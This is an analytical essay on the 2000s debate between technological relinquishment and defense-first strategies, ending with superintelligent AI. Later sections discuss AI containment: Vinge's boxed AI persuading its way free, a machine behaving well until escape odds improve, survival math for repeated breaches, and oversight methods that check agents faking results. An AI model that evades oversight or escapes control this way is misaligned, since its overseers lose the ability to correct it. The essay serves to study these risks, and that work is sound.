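# Why the defense-first case against technological restraint had no clear answer for superintelligent AI

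## The argument over restraint and defense that began in 2000

In 2000, technologists and futurists began arguing in public about whether society should stop developing certain technologies before they caused a catastrophe. The technologies were genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines and materials at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which the participants called GNR. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started the argument with an essay in the April issue of *Wired*. He thought some of this research was too dangerous to pursue and proposed giving it up, which he called relinquishment. His critics, chief among them the inventor Ray Kurzweil, took the defense-first position that giving up research would leave people less safe and that it would be better to develop protective technologies faster than the dangerous ones.

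The critics worked out defenses against engineered viruses and self-copying nanomachines, but had much less to offer on the R, which stood for robotics. Kurzweil took it to mean strong AI, his term for machine intelligence at or above the human level. Superintelligence goes further, far exceeding the best human minds in nearly every field. Others tackled the machine's goals directly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also rejected relinquishment, coined the term Friendly AI for an AI designed to have benevolent goals and to keep them as it improves itself. Alignment is the present-day field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

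### What Joy feared

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference and received part of a preprint of Kurzweil's next book. Until then he had considered thinking robots science fiction, but trends in molecular electronics persuaded him that by 2030 people could mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot.

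He feared a different disaster from each technology. Genetic engineering could let an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory release what he called a White Plague, after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist spreads a disease that strikes selectively. Nanotechnology could produce "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves, outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere. Joy took this idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had introduced him and many other readers to the promise of the field. He also thought it was a small step from one intelligent robot to a species of them, each able to build improved copies of itself.

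Joy saw self-replication as the link between these technologies, because a replicator can multiply while a bomb explodes only once. He added that building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups could cause mass destruction. Companies were also developing them for profit in the open market, whereas governments had kept most work on the older weapons in their own laboratories.

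Robots fit this scheme awkwardly, because the two passages about machines that Joy quoted at length have little to do with copying. One came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil had quoted in his book. Kaczynski imagined people handing over one decision after another because the machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. The other came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who compared humans to the South American marsupials that northern mammals displaced. He thought robot industries would bid up the price of matter and energy until people could no longer afford to live. In both stories humans lose because the machines are more capable, and Kaczynski's could happen with a single system that never copied itself. Joy nevertheless summed up the danger of all three technologies as runaway replication,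 and most of his critics answered him on those terms.

### What he proposed

Joy considered defense and rejected it. Drexler had suggested a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that such a shield could attack the biosphere itself. He wrote only a few lines about shields against robots and engineered organisms. He judged these technologies too powerful for anyone to shield against in the time available, and expected the work on shields to have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. He did not say what a shield against robots would consist of, or ask whether an intelligent opponent would pose a different problem from a germ.

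That left relinquishment, which Joy defined as holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the United States reasoned that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that developed them would end up arming its enemies. International conventions then banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

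Joy acknowledged that limits on GNR would be much harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Nuclear work had separated fairly well into civilian and military parts, and a bomb test gives off radioactivity that other countries can measure. A gene laboratory has no such signature, and its commercial and military uses look alike. Inspectors would need access to private companies and their computer networks, and Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct modeled on the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it.

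### Broad and fine-grained relinquishment

Much of the debate that followed was about how much technology Joy wanted to give up. Broad relinquishment means abandoning a whole field, such as nanotechnology. It avoids having to predict which projects in the field will prove dangerous, but it also loses the field's medical and economic benefits.

Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up specific dangerous designs and continuing with the rest. It sacrifices far less, provided someone can identify the dangerous designs in advance. People could do this for nanotechnology. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, cited a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that grew up around Drexler's ideas, that engineers should not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. His second example was a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Under the "broadcast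 architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server each time it copied itself.

Kurzweil read Joy as an advocate of broad relinquishment, but Joy's essay was less sweeping. Joy approved, with conditions, of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, and he wrote of relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies without listing them. In the autumn of 2000 he told a conference audience that he wanted common sense and that people had misread him as seeking to ban research, according to a *Wired* report relayed in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research*. This understated his essay, which had proposed limits on knowledge itself. Still, Kurzweil had debated Joy in public and in private, and he came to think that they differed mainly over the "granularity" of what to give up. On biology and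 nanotechnology, the two men may have been closer than their reputations suggested. Their positions on AI can't be compared in this way, because neither essay named a kind of AI system that a fine-grained rule would forbid.

### The defense-first reply

The people who answered Joy mostly shared his estimate of what was coming. Kurzweil wrote that he often defended Joy against skeptics who thought the technologies impossible, and Joy quoted Kurzweil as giving humanity only a better than even chance of surviving them. They also moved in the same circles. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) records that Joy, Drexler and Merkle all attended a Foresight meeting that spring.

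Kurzweil first argued that broad relinquishment was not feasible. In his view, a long trend toward miniaturization leads to nanotechnology, and many unconnected projects advance it, so there is no central program to shut down. He thought a ban would drive the work underground, out of reach of ethics and regulation, and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. It would also mean telling cancer patients that research on their treatment had stopped because someone might misuse it.

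The argument for putting defense first was partly about timing. Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes Glenn Reynolds, a member of Foresight's board, suggesting that dangerous uses may have the advantage early in a technology's life, but that people can probably contain them once it matures. On this view, limits that slow constructive work lengthen "the window of vulnerability." Merkle added a political argument in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), saying that democracies should keep up vigorous research under public scrutiny, partly to get ahead of secret programs in undemocratic states.

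All of this assumes that a mature technology favors the defender. Kurzweil's evidence was the history of computer viruses. People first feared that viruses would wreck computer networks, but he estimated that antivirus software and similar measures had held the damage to well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computing. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone, and replied that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator. The comparison is fair for replicators but has less bearing on intelligent machines, because the people who wrote viruses and the people who stopped them were roughly equal in ability.

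Max More, the philosopher behind the Extropy Institute, a think tank devoted to human enhancement, took a harder line in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unworkable, since six billion people would never agree to it, and "ethically appalling," since it would prolong disease and aging. He accepted some fine-grained restraint but expected the careless and the malevolent to ignore it. He therefore argued that open societies had to stay ahead of everyone else, and that holding back alone would amount to unilateral disarmament. Kurzweil put more trust in institutions and wanted the protections to include regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. The two also differed in their values. More ranked the growth of knowledge above mere survival, so he wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not follow that people should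 choose it.

### What the replies offered against AI

*Promise and Peril* opens with Joy's three dangers in order: designer pathogens, self-replicating nanomachines, and robots more intelligent than people. Kurzweil repeated Joy's worry about the robots as a question, asking who could count on them "to remain reliably friendly to mere humans," and never came back to it. Both of his examples of fine-grained relinquishment concern nanomachines. He concluded that the broadcast architecture could work in biology only if nanotechnology one day replaced DNA. He mentioned intelligence once more, as a reason nanomachines might be more dangerous than germs, but proposed no safeguard against it.

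His remaining measures were more general: ethical guidelines, regulatory oversight, surveillance, and "immune" responses tailored to each technology. These could be read broadly enough to cover AI, and Kurzweil may have meant them to be, but he did not suggest what an immune response to a machine smarter than its makers would be. He gave the same list in a letter to *Technology Review*, printed in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. There he argued that technology can be dangerous without reaching human intelligence, and he gave the example of software viruses, which copy themselves. His opponent in that exchange, Michael Dertouzos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also rejected relinquishment, but as a skeptic. Dertouzos thought that nobody had grounds to say whether machine intelligence would ever arrive, so he had little reason to see the missing safeguard as urgent.

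*Promise and Peril* set out a program of defense in some detail for a general audience, but no part of it addressed the third danger Kurzweil had named. That does not show he had no view on that danger. *Promise and Peril* was a short magazine article, and his book of the year before had described a future in which people gradually add machine intelligence to their own. Joy had read the book and doubted that a mind downloaded into a machine would still be human.

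More did address superintelligent AI. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and remarked that artificial superintelligence had received less attention than nanotechnology. He called for more thought about how to limit a "runaway independent superintelligent AI" and for preventive measures against "rogue AIs," but he named no such measures. For nanotechnology he could cite designs, including Drexler's idea of machines that stop working without some rare ingredient. For AI he borrowed a slogan from the software business, "embrace and extend." He argued that people should absorb each advance in computing by weaving it into their economy and connecting it to their bodies, and that the faster they did so, the smaller the risk of a runaway. "They become part of us," he wrote. This would remove the adversary by merging it with the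 defender, but it works only if people can absorb machine intelligence as fast as it grows, and More gave no reason to expect that they could.

Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had worked in artificial intelligence, proposed the same remedy. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) argued that people who understand intelligence well enough to build it will understand it well enough to increase their own. He took for granted two things the argument requires, that the builders would understand what they had built and that the knowledge would carry over from computers to brains.

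J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist in the Foresight circle, gave a different kind of answer in *Ethics for Machines* (Hall, 2000). He assumed that machines would become much more intelligent than people soon after matching them. He warned against programming them with special rules to protect humans, because a smarter machine would find the loopholes or rewrite the rules. He wanted to build in a conscience, a general moral sense that the machines would value for their own reasons, and he observed that almost nobody had researched how to make one. The paper contained no shield, but Drexler, who had proposed the nanotechnological shield, strongly recommended it, according to Foresight Institute's *"Ethics for Machines" paper*.

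Hall was writing about rules inside the machine, but his reasoning also applies to barriers outside it. A vaccine's designers work against something that cannot read their research, as would the designers of a shield against gray goo. People designing defenses against a superintelligent machine would face an opponent that could read their research and think about it better than they can. It is unclear what the defense-first camp could offer against such a machine.

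## How each technology was meant to guard against the one before

Kurzweil returned to the problem five years later in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In its eighth chapter he reused much of *Promise and Peril*, but also explained how each technology would protect people from the one before. Nanotechnology would end the danger from engineered viruses, and strong AI would end the danger from nanobots, which are robots built at the scale of molecules. He then named "unfriendly" AI as a greater danger still, but had no later technology to protect people from it.

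### The order of the defenses

Kurzweil thought biotechnology had reached its critical stage by 2005, because people had the means to design pathogens. Natural viruses rarely combine easy transmission with a high death rate, but a designer could combine them and add a long incubation period, so the virus would infect many people before anyone noticed it. He regarded the SARS outbreak of 2003 as a dry run. By the estimates he cited, SARS killed 14 to 20 percent of the people who caught it, but the world still contained it.

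For the near term, he wanted drugs that work against viruses in general, since nobody would have time to develop a countermeasure for each new one. His main example was RNA interference, which blocks the gene expression that nearly all infections depend on. He also wanted random blood testing worldwide to catch unknown pathogens early, and he urged the US Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defense. He predicted that the window for malicious use of engineered viruses would close in the 2020s, when people would have "fully effective antiviral technologies based on nanobots."

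Nanobots able to hunt down any virus would be far stronger and faster than anything biological, and Kurzweil accepted that hostile ones would therefore be more dangerous than viruses. He expected people to start deploying defenses against them in the late 2010s, and he thought a reliable immune system would be one of the great political issues of the 2020s and 2030s. Strong AI would "ultimately" protect against this danger too. He gave no date for this, although elsewhere in the book he expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. If those dates were right, people would have to hold off hostile nanobots for about ten years before strong AI could help.

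Each defense in this chain is also the next threat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already observed that nanotechnology might end the worry about biological weapons but would carry hazards of its own. Kurzweil took the pattern as a reason to move faster. "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he said in a magazine piece excerpted in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003). But people can win such a race only while a stronger technology is still to come, and nothing in his chain comes after strong AI.

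### The stealth attack

Kurzweil calculated how quickly self-replicating nanobots could use up the carbon in Earth's living matter. He estimated that this matter contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that one nanobot would contain about 10⁶, so it would take about 10³⁹ nanobots to use up all the carbon. A single nanobot would reach that number in about 130 doublings, because 2¹³⁰ is roughly 10³⁹. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had estimated that a nanobot would need at least 100 seconds or so to copy itself. At that rate, 130 doublings would take about three and a half hours. If either carbon estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the total would change by only ten doublings, or about 17 minutes.

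In practice the destruction would be slower, because nanobots are too small to travel fast. Kurzweil expected the damage to take weeks to circle the globe, and people would notice it. A cleverer attacker would work in two phases. In the first, the nanobots would spread for several weeks while using only one in every thousand trillion (10¹⁵) carbon atoms. In the second, each nanobot would start copying itself where it was. One nanobot becomes a thousand trillion after about fifty doublings, which take roughly ninety minutes at 100 seconds each.

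For most of that time there would be little to see. After forty of the fifty doublings, more than an hour into the second phase, the nanobots would have consumed about a thousandth of the biomass. They would consume the rest in the next 17 minutes.

Safeguards inside the nanobots would not stop a deliberate attacker. Kurzweil thought the Foresight Institute's guidelines could probably prevent accidents, but he explained how someone could defeat the broadcast architecture. Under that scheme, a nanobot must not pass its copying codes to the next generation, but an attacker could alter the design so that it did. Designers could limit each nanobot's memory so that it couldn't hold the full code, but the attacker could add more. Encryption could also be broken, as it had been for music files. Kurzweil concluded that each layer of protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so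 people would also need a standing defense, the technological immune system.

### How the immune system would respond

First, sentinel nanobots in the environment and in human bodies would look for rogue machines that copy themselves. In the stealth attack, they would have a few weeks to find something present at one part in a thousand trillion. In an invented conversation at the end of the chapter, Kurzweil has a character called Molly ask how they could possibly do this. His own character, Ray, replies that the human body faces the same problem and that even a single foreign protein can trigger its production of antibodies. The comparison makes sensitive detection plausible but doesn't explain how to build a sentinel.

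Once the sentinels raise the alarm, defenders have to destroy the intruders faster than the intruders multiply. Kurzweil rejected proposals to seed the biosphere with a fixed concentration of defenders, because the intruders would win once their concentration was significantly higher. Freitas suggested placing factories in advance that could make large numbers of defenders but could not copy themselves. Kurzweil thought this would be enough in the early stages, but he expected that the defenders would later have to copy themselves on the spot, as the T cells of the human immune system do.

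The arithmetic of doubling supports him. A factory with a fixed output eventually falls behind anything that keeps doubling. Even self-copying defenders would have to start early. If both sides started with equal numbers and doubled every 100 seconds, attackers with a 17-minute head start would outnumber defenders by about a thousand to one for as long as both kept doubling.

Kurzweil listed self-copying defenders as an exception to the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that can replicate in nature. He has another character, Charles Darwin, point out that seeding the biomass with defenders is the same as the first phase of the stealth attack. Ray answers that the defenders are programmed to protect people. When Darwin remarks that software can be modified, Ray can only agree that "we'll have to be careful about that."

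Joy worried that a shield might attack the biosphere. Kurzweil replied that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body, yet nobody would choose to live without one. The comparison shows that a dangerous defense can be worth having. It is weaker evidence that people could build a good one quickly, since animal immune systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

### What the defense depends on

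The defenders would also have to keep pace with attackers who change their designs, and Kurzweil relied on strong AI for this. When Molly asks about it, Ray presents it as good news, saying it will be smart enough to help people keep their defenses ahead of malevolent nanotechnology. "Assuming it's on our side," says Ned Ludd, a character named after the Luddites' legendary machine-breaker. Ray answers, "Indeed," and the chapter ends there. If the AI is not on people's side, they face a threat from the AI itself and also lose their defense against nanobots.

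An immune system can work only under certain conditions, and viruses and nanobots come closer to meeting them than a hostile AI does. One condition is that the sentinels can recognize an attacker. A virus carries foreign proteins, and a rogue nanobot can be detected because it copies itself, although the stealth attack shows how a designer could keep that signal faint until the end. A harmful AI might have no such signature, because it could run on the same kind of computer as a helpful one and behave the same way until it had a reason to act differently.

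People also have to survive the early failures and learn from them. Kurzweil argued that a nanotechnological immune system would develop even if nobody set out to create one, because antivirus software had developed that way, through "incremental responses to each new challenge." Yet in the same chapter he agreed with Bostrom and Freitas that people cannot rely on trial and error when one failure could end humanity. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the software industry could learn from viruses that only destroyed some files, but nobody would survive a successful stealth attack to learn from it.

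Drexler had proposed a way around this difficulty in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he called such defenses active shields. He wanted engineers, hobbyists and automated engineering systems to build threats and shields and set them against each other inside sealed laboratories, so that the failures would be small. He therefore gave AI a part in designing the shields almost twenty years before Kurzweil's book. Drexler also warned that thinking machines, like replicators, were a basic threat to human life, but he described the active shield as a defense against replicators.

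Speed also matters, because defenders have to adapt at least as fast as attackers. Kurzweil believed they had done so in software, which was almost unregulated. He feared they would fail in medicine, because scientists working on a treatment have to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration, while bioterrorists face no such review. He wanted regulators to move faster and defenses to stay a step or more ahead of the threat, or at least "no more than a quick step behind." Even that short a delay could be too long against an attack that takes ninety minutes.

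The defense also has an advantage against nanobots because, like germs, they cannot study it. A nanobot's designer can plan around the defense, but is about as clever as the defenders and does most of the planning before releasing the nanobot. A hostile strong AI could keep planning throughout the attack, and Kurzweil conceded that no purely technical strategy would work against it.

### Which technology should come first

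Yudkowsky saw the same links between the technologies and concluded that people should build safe AI before nanotechnology. In a January 2001 mailing list discussion of active shields, he argued that humanity would face two risks if nanotechnology came first, because a successful shield "can't build a Friendly AI," but only one if greater-than-human intelligence came first, because a Friendly AI could help deal with nanotechnology (Yudkowsky, 2001).

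He had little faith in shields. Two days later, Yudkowsky told the list that he could see no way of developing nanotechnology that did not end in a short war. Offensive weapons had overpowered defenses since the invention of the intercontinental missile, he argued, and nanotechnology would widen the gap while removing the factors that had so far prevented nuclear war. He expressed humanity's chance of survival as a product:

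P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it Friendly)

The formula has no term for getting through nanotechnology first, so it sets the chance of doing that at zero. By June, Yudkowsky (2001) had given a version of the argument that did not need this extreme assumption. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he allowed that at the limit of technology the contest between offense and defense "could go either way." He still thought AI was safer than nanotechnology, but he called that logically irrelevant. He argued instead that success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. For example, a Friendly AI employed in nanotechnology could work on immune systems and refuse to develop weapons.

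Yudkowsky (2006) still doubted shields. In a draft chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he argued that a weapon usually requires much less sophistication than a defense against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox before anyone had a vaccine, and no shield can deflect a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on deterrence. Although defenses eventually caught up with smallpox, and Kurzweil could point to antivirus software, the examples show that defenses often arrive late, and a late defense is useless against a stealth attack.

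Bostrom reached similar conclusions. He thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to build than a global immune system, so he expected a period of vulnerability between the two. He generally favored slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. This resembles the defense-first position but also allows deliberate delay. He wanted to speed up superintelligence in particular, because it would make nanotechnology advance faster and so shorten the vulnerable period. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

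Some people on Yudkowsky's mailing list disagreed. John Marlow considered nanotechnology the biggest risk he could see but favored it anyway, because he thought its benefits were nearly limitless. He opposed building an AI smarter than people, which he thought offered "only certain disaster." Yudkowsky answered that a ban would have to last forever, or some later generation would face the same problem. He added that nanotechnology would make the problem worse by producing computers thousands or millions of times as powerful as a human brain. Those computers would let anyone create an AI by brute force, without the understanding needed to make it safe.

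Eugene Leitl sided with Joy that April but asked for less, only that researchers "hold the horses until we're ready." Yudkowsky replied by comparing two gambles. The first carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The second has a 1 percent chance of no risk and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk, for a total risk of about 59 percent. He thought Joy was drawn to the second because Joy could not accept any risk to humanity's existence as necessary. The numbers were only illustrative, and they rested on an assumption Leitl disputed, that restraint almost always fails and makes matters worse. Yudkowsky assumed this because he thought rogue groups would carry on in secret.

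Which technology it is safer to build first depends on three probabilities. Let *a* be the chance of handling AI safely if it comes first, *n* the chance of surviving nanotechnology without AI's help, and *b* the chance of handling AI safely if it comes after nanotechnology. If a safe AI can handle the dangers of nanotechnology, the chance of survival is about *a* if AI comes first and *n* × *b* if nanotechnology does. Building AI first is therefore better unless the delay improves the odds of handling AI safely by enough to offset the danger of facing nanotechnology without AI. If *n* is one half, building nanotechnology first is better only if *b* is more than twice *a*.

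Yudkowsky expected *b* to be lower than *a*. He argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely, so each year of delay lets less capable people attempt it. Leitl's phrase "until we're ready" implies the opposite, that people would use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. In 2001 so few people were working on AI safety that nobody could say how much another decade of work would achieve.

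AI has since advanced much further than molecular nanotechnology, and nobody has built a nanobot of the kind Kurzweil described. The technologies are arriving in the order Yudkowsky preferred, but he argued for developing safe AI first. If the first superintelligent AI is hostile, people gain nothing from having avoided nanotechnology.

Bostrom thought nanotechnology would do little to help with AI, with one exception. It would make copying human minds into computers much easier, so people who thought this the best route to superintelligence might want nanotechnology first. The exception matters more for Kurzweil, who expected nanobots in the brain to merge people with their machines. If that merger could protect people from a hostile AI, the case for building AI before nanotechnology would be much weaker.

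## Why defenses fail against a more intelligent adversary

Kurzweil relied on merger and shared values because he thought no barrier would hold a strong AI. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the broadcast architecture works only because nanobots lack intelligence, and that an intelligent machine would easily overcome such a barrier. A few pages later, he argued more generally that no purely technical strategy would work against strong AI, because greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent" the measures of a lesser one.

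He did not set the argument out in steps, but it needs four premises:

1. People can design a defense only against attacks they can foresee.
2. A machine more intelligent than they are can always find an attack they did not foresee.
3. The machine will want to carry out that attack.
4. People cannot recover once the attack succeeds.

If all four claims are true, people cannot design a defense that keeps them safe from such a machine. Kurzweil explicitly stated only one of them, that the machine can always find a way. He assumed its motive and took the point about recovery from Yudkowsky.

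Kurzweil's two passages also reach different conclusions. In the first, he concludes that there can be "no absolute protection" against strong AI. That is a modest claim, because there is no absolute protection against viruses either, and he still wanted defenses against those. In the later passage, he denies that any technical strategy is workable. To get from the first claim to the second, he needs the premise that people cannot recover when a defense fails, because if they can, a defense that sometimes fails is still worth having.

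The first passage also overstates its case by treating intelligence as enough to defeat a barrier. Prisons hold people about as intelligent as their guards, so the argument works only if the prisoner is far more capable than the guard.

### Vinge's prisoner

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had described such a gap twelve years earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He was arguing partly against Drexler, who thought people could confine such machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical."

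Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a narrow channel of communication to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He argued that over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

At a ratio of a million to one, a year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the masters. If a master takes an hour to answer a message, the prisoner has 114 years to plan the next one. In one week outside, the prisoner lives through about 19,000 years, which is longer than people have been farming.

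The prisoner's position is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because it receives information only as fast as its masters send it. If they send ten messages in a week, it has 19,000 years of its own time to study those ten messages. It can learn more from them than a slower mind could, but it cannot run experiments on its masters without waiting for them to respond. The masters also control the computer and could run it more slowly, although they would then lose much of the benefit they built it for. The plan also works only if the masters follow the prisoner's advice without understanding where it leads.

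Vinge thought speed was the lesser danger. He called a fast version of a human mind "weakly superhuman" and doubted that it would last more than a few weeks of outside time. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. If a machine surpassed people as people surpass dogs, extra time would not help them foresee an attack, and slowing the machine down would not close the gap.

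He had a separate objection to building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous design. The owners would then remove the defense themselves, without the machine having to outwit it. Kurzweil's argument does not cover this failure. The same competition could also defeat physical barriers if they made a machine less useful than its rivals.

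### When one breach is final

Even a good defense can fail if an adversary tries often enough. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the defense survives *n* of them is:

P(survival) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of breaching a defense, 100 attempts will produce one breach on average. A company that can restore its files from a backup can tolerate that rate, and antivirus software, Kurzweil's favorite example, has worked in roughly this way. If a single breach is irreversible, the same defense has only about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 attempts. To survive them with 99 percent probability, it would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per attempt.

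*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to define a "control half-life," the time after which people have an even chance of having lost control for good. If they face a 1 percent risk once a month, the half-life is 69 months, or a little under six years. The paper calls the risk per occasion the "Compton constant," after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story the paper describes as apocryphal, Compton put the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere at less than three in 100,000. A monthly risk of three in 100,000 would give a half-life of about 1,900 years. People can also lengthen the half-life by taking the risk less often.

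These calculations leave out what the defenders learn from failed attempts. Suppose they notice half of the failures and switch the machine off permanently after the first one they notice. With the same 1 percent chance per attempt, its chance of ever getting out falls to about 2 percent, because the defenders will probably catch it within the first few tries. If they notice only a tenth of the failures, its chance is about 9 percent. A machine that understood this would not make a hundred poor attempts. It would behave well until it had a much better chance of getting out, and the defenders could infer little about that attempt from their past successes.

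Kurzweil, who associated the problem of recovery with Yudkowsky, wrote that a self-improving strong AI cannot be recalled, so its initial design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors." Yudkowsky was using the phrase by September 2000, when someone on a mailing list asked him who had ever gotten anything right the first time. In *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky (2000) conceded that a design with no errors was improbable, but he thought one with no nonrecoverable errors "should be doable." He reasoned that the programmers can correct their mistakes while the AI is stupid, and that the AI can recognize the mistakes itself once it is smart.

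There is a dangerous intermediate stage when the AI is too capable for its programmers to correct but does not yet regard their mistakes as mistakes. Even if it recognized that it differed from what they intended, it would not correct itself unless it also wanted to change.

Kurzweil repeated Yudkowsky's demand but said no one could be certain of meeting it. That uncertainty is serious because, under the survival formula, people who face the same chance of final failure every year, however small, will eventually fail. They can survive indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling. Yudkowsky's plan could keep lowering it, since an AI that wants to correct its errors gets better at finding them as it improves. A barrier, by contrast, becomes less reliable as the machine behind it becomes more capable.

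### Does greater intelligence always find a way?

In some contests, extra intelligence doesn't help. In Counting-to-21, two players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then, after each of the opponent's moves, adding the number that makes the two moves sum to five, so that the total goes to 6, 11, 16 and 21. A superintelligent opponent who moves second will lose to a child who knows this rule. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play the game and found that the models' results stopped improving once the models had discovered the best strategy. The researchers call this "task saturation."

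"Always" is therefore too strong. A defender who could turn the whole problem into a game of this kind would not need to be as intelligent as the attacker.

Mathematical proof is one possible defense against a more intelligent adversary. If people prove that a program never sends data outside a certain channel, no program running on sound hardware can get around the proof, however intelligent it is. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A language model breaks the user's instructions into small factual questions about what the agent did. Software called a solver then uses logic to check whether the answers satisfy the instructions.

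In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and, if the agent books a flight, a hotel from the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, but the flight lands on March 16 and the hotel booking starts on March 15. The solver accepts the price and rejects the dates. The agent cannot change this result by arguing, because the solver uses only the facts, not the agent's explanations.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on records of agents that had either done a task honestly or faked the result. Ordinary language models judged the records with 78 to 85 percent accuracy for small agents but only 62 to 71 percent for agents about ten times as large. With the solver, accuracy stayed between 91 and 96 percent, even when the model answering the factual questions was a tenth of the agent's size. This is good evidence that a weaker judge can check a stronger agent on some tasks. On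 two other sets of tests, covering unsafe behavior and complicated errands, accuracy ranged from 64 to 84 percent.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because language models misread what the user wanted or what the agent had done. A proof shows only that the agent followed the rule as written, and Hall warned in 2000 that a smarter machine would find the loopholes in its rules. Zhou and colleagues also decided which records were honest by a majority vote of three of the strongest models available, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with those models. This method could not supply the correct answers needed to test a machine more intelligent than every other.

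Physical limits also bind any intelligence. A computer cannot think without power, and a machine with no connection to the world cannot affect it. But people build such machines to use their output, and Drexler's plan depended on using it. Vinge's prisoner escapes through that output, the one opening its masters have to leave, without breaking a wall.

They could make that opening safer by accepting only advice they can check. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol on this principle for a person who has to decide whether to trust a model's answer. The person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks, each of which has a limited chance of letting a false claim through. Repetition helps an attacker wear down a barrier, but here it helps the defender. If a false claim has an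 even chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has about one chance in a million of passing twenty in a row.

The masters could also consult a second machine. In a method called debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites several experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single model that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Vinge's masters have only one adviser, which puts them in the worse position. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points to mathematical guarantees for a version of debate, but the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

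Checking works best on claims that break down into steps with clear answers, as a proof or a short program may. Advice on running an economy does not break down this way, and its results may take years to appear.

Defenders may have more resources than their adversary. Police can catch a thief who is cleverer than any one of them because there are many officers, they can take their time, and they control the records and the roads. People guarding an AI would start with similar advantages, including control of its hardware. These can make up for a modest gap in intelligence, but they seem much less likely to make up for a gap like the one between dogs and people.

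The exceptions to Kurzweil's rule are therefore situations in which the defender can set the rules or check every step. In other situations, his argument holds even if a superintelligent machine would not always find a way through, provided that one breach is final and people can never be confident they have closed off every way.

### A machine that does not want to escape

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, questioned the premise that a more intelligent machine would want to get around human defenses. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he found it puzzling that the book gave detailed disaster scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. He then quoted Kurzweil's claim that a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. "This is not true," he wrote, if people design the machine so that it does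 not want to get around them.

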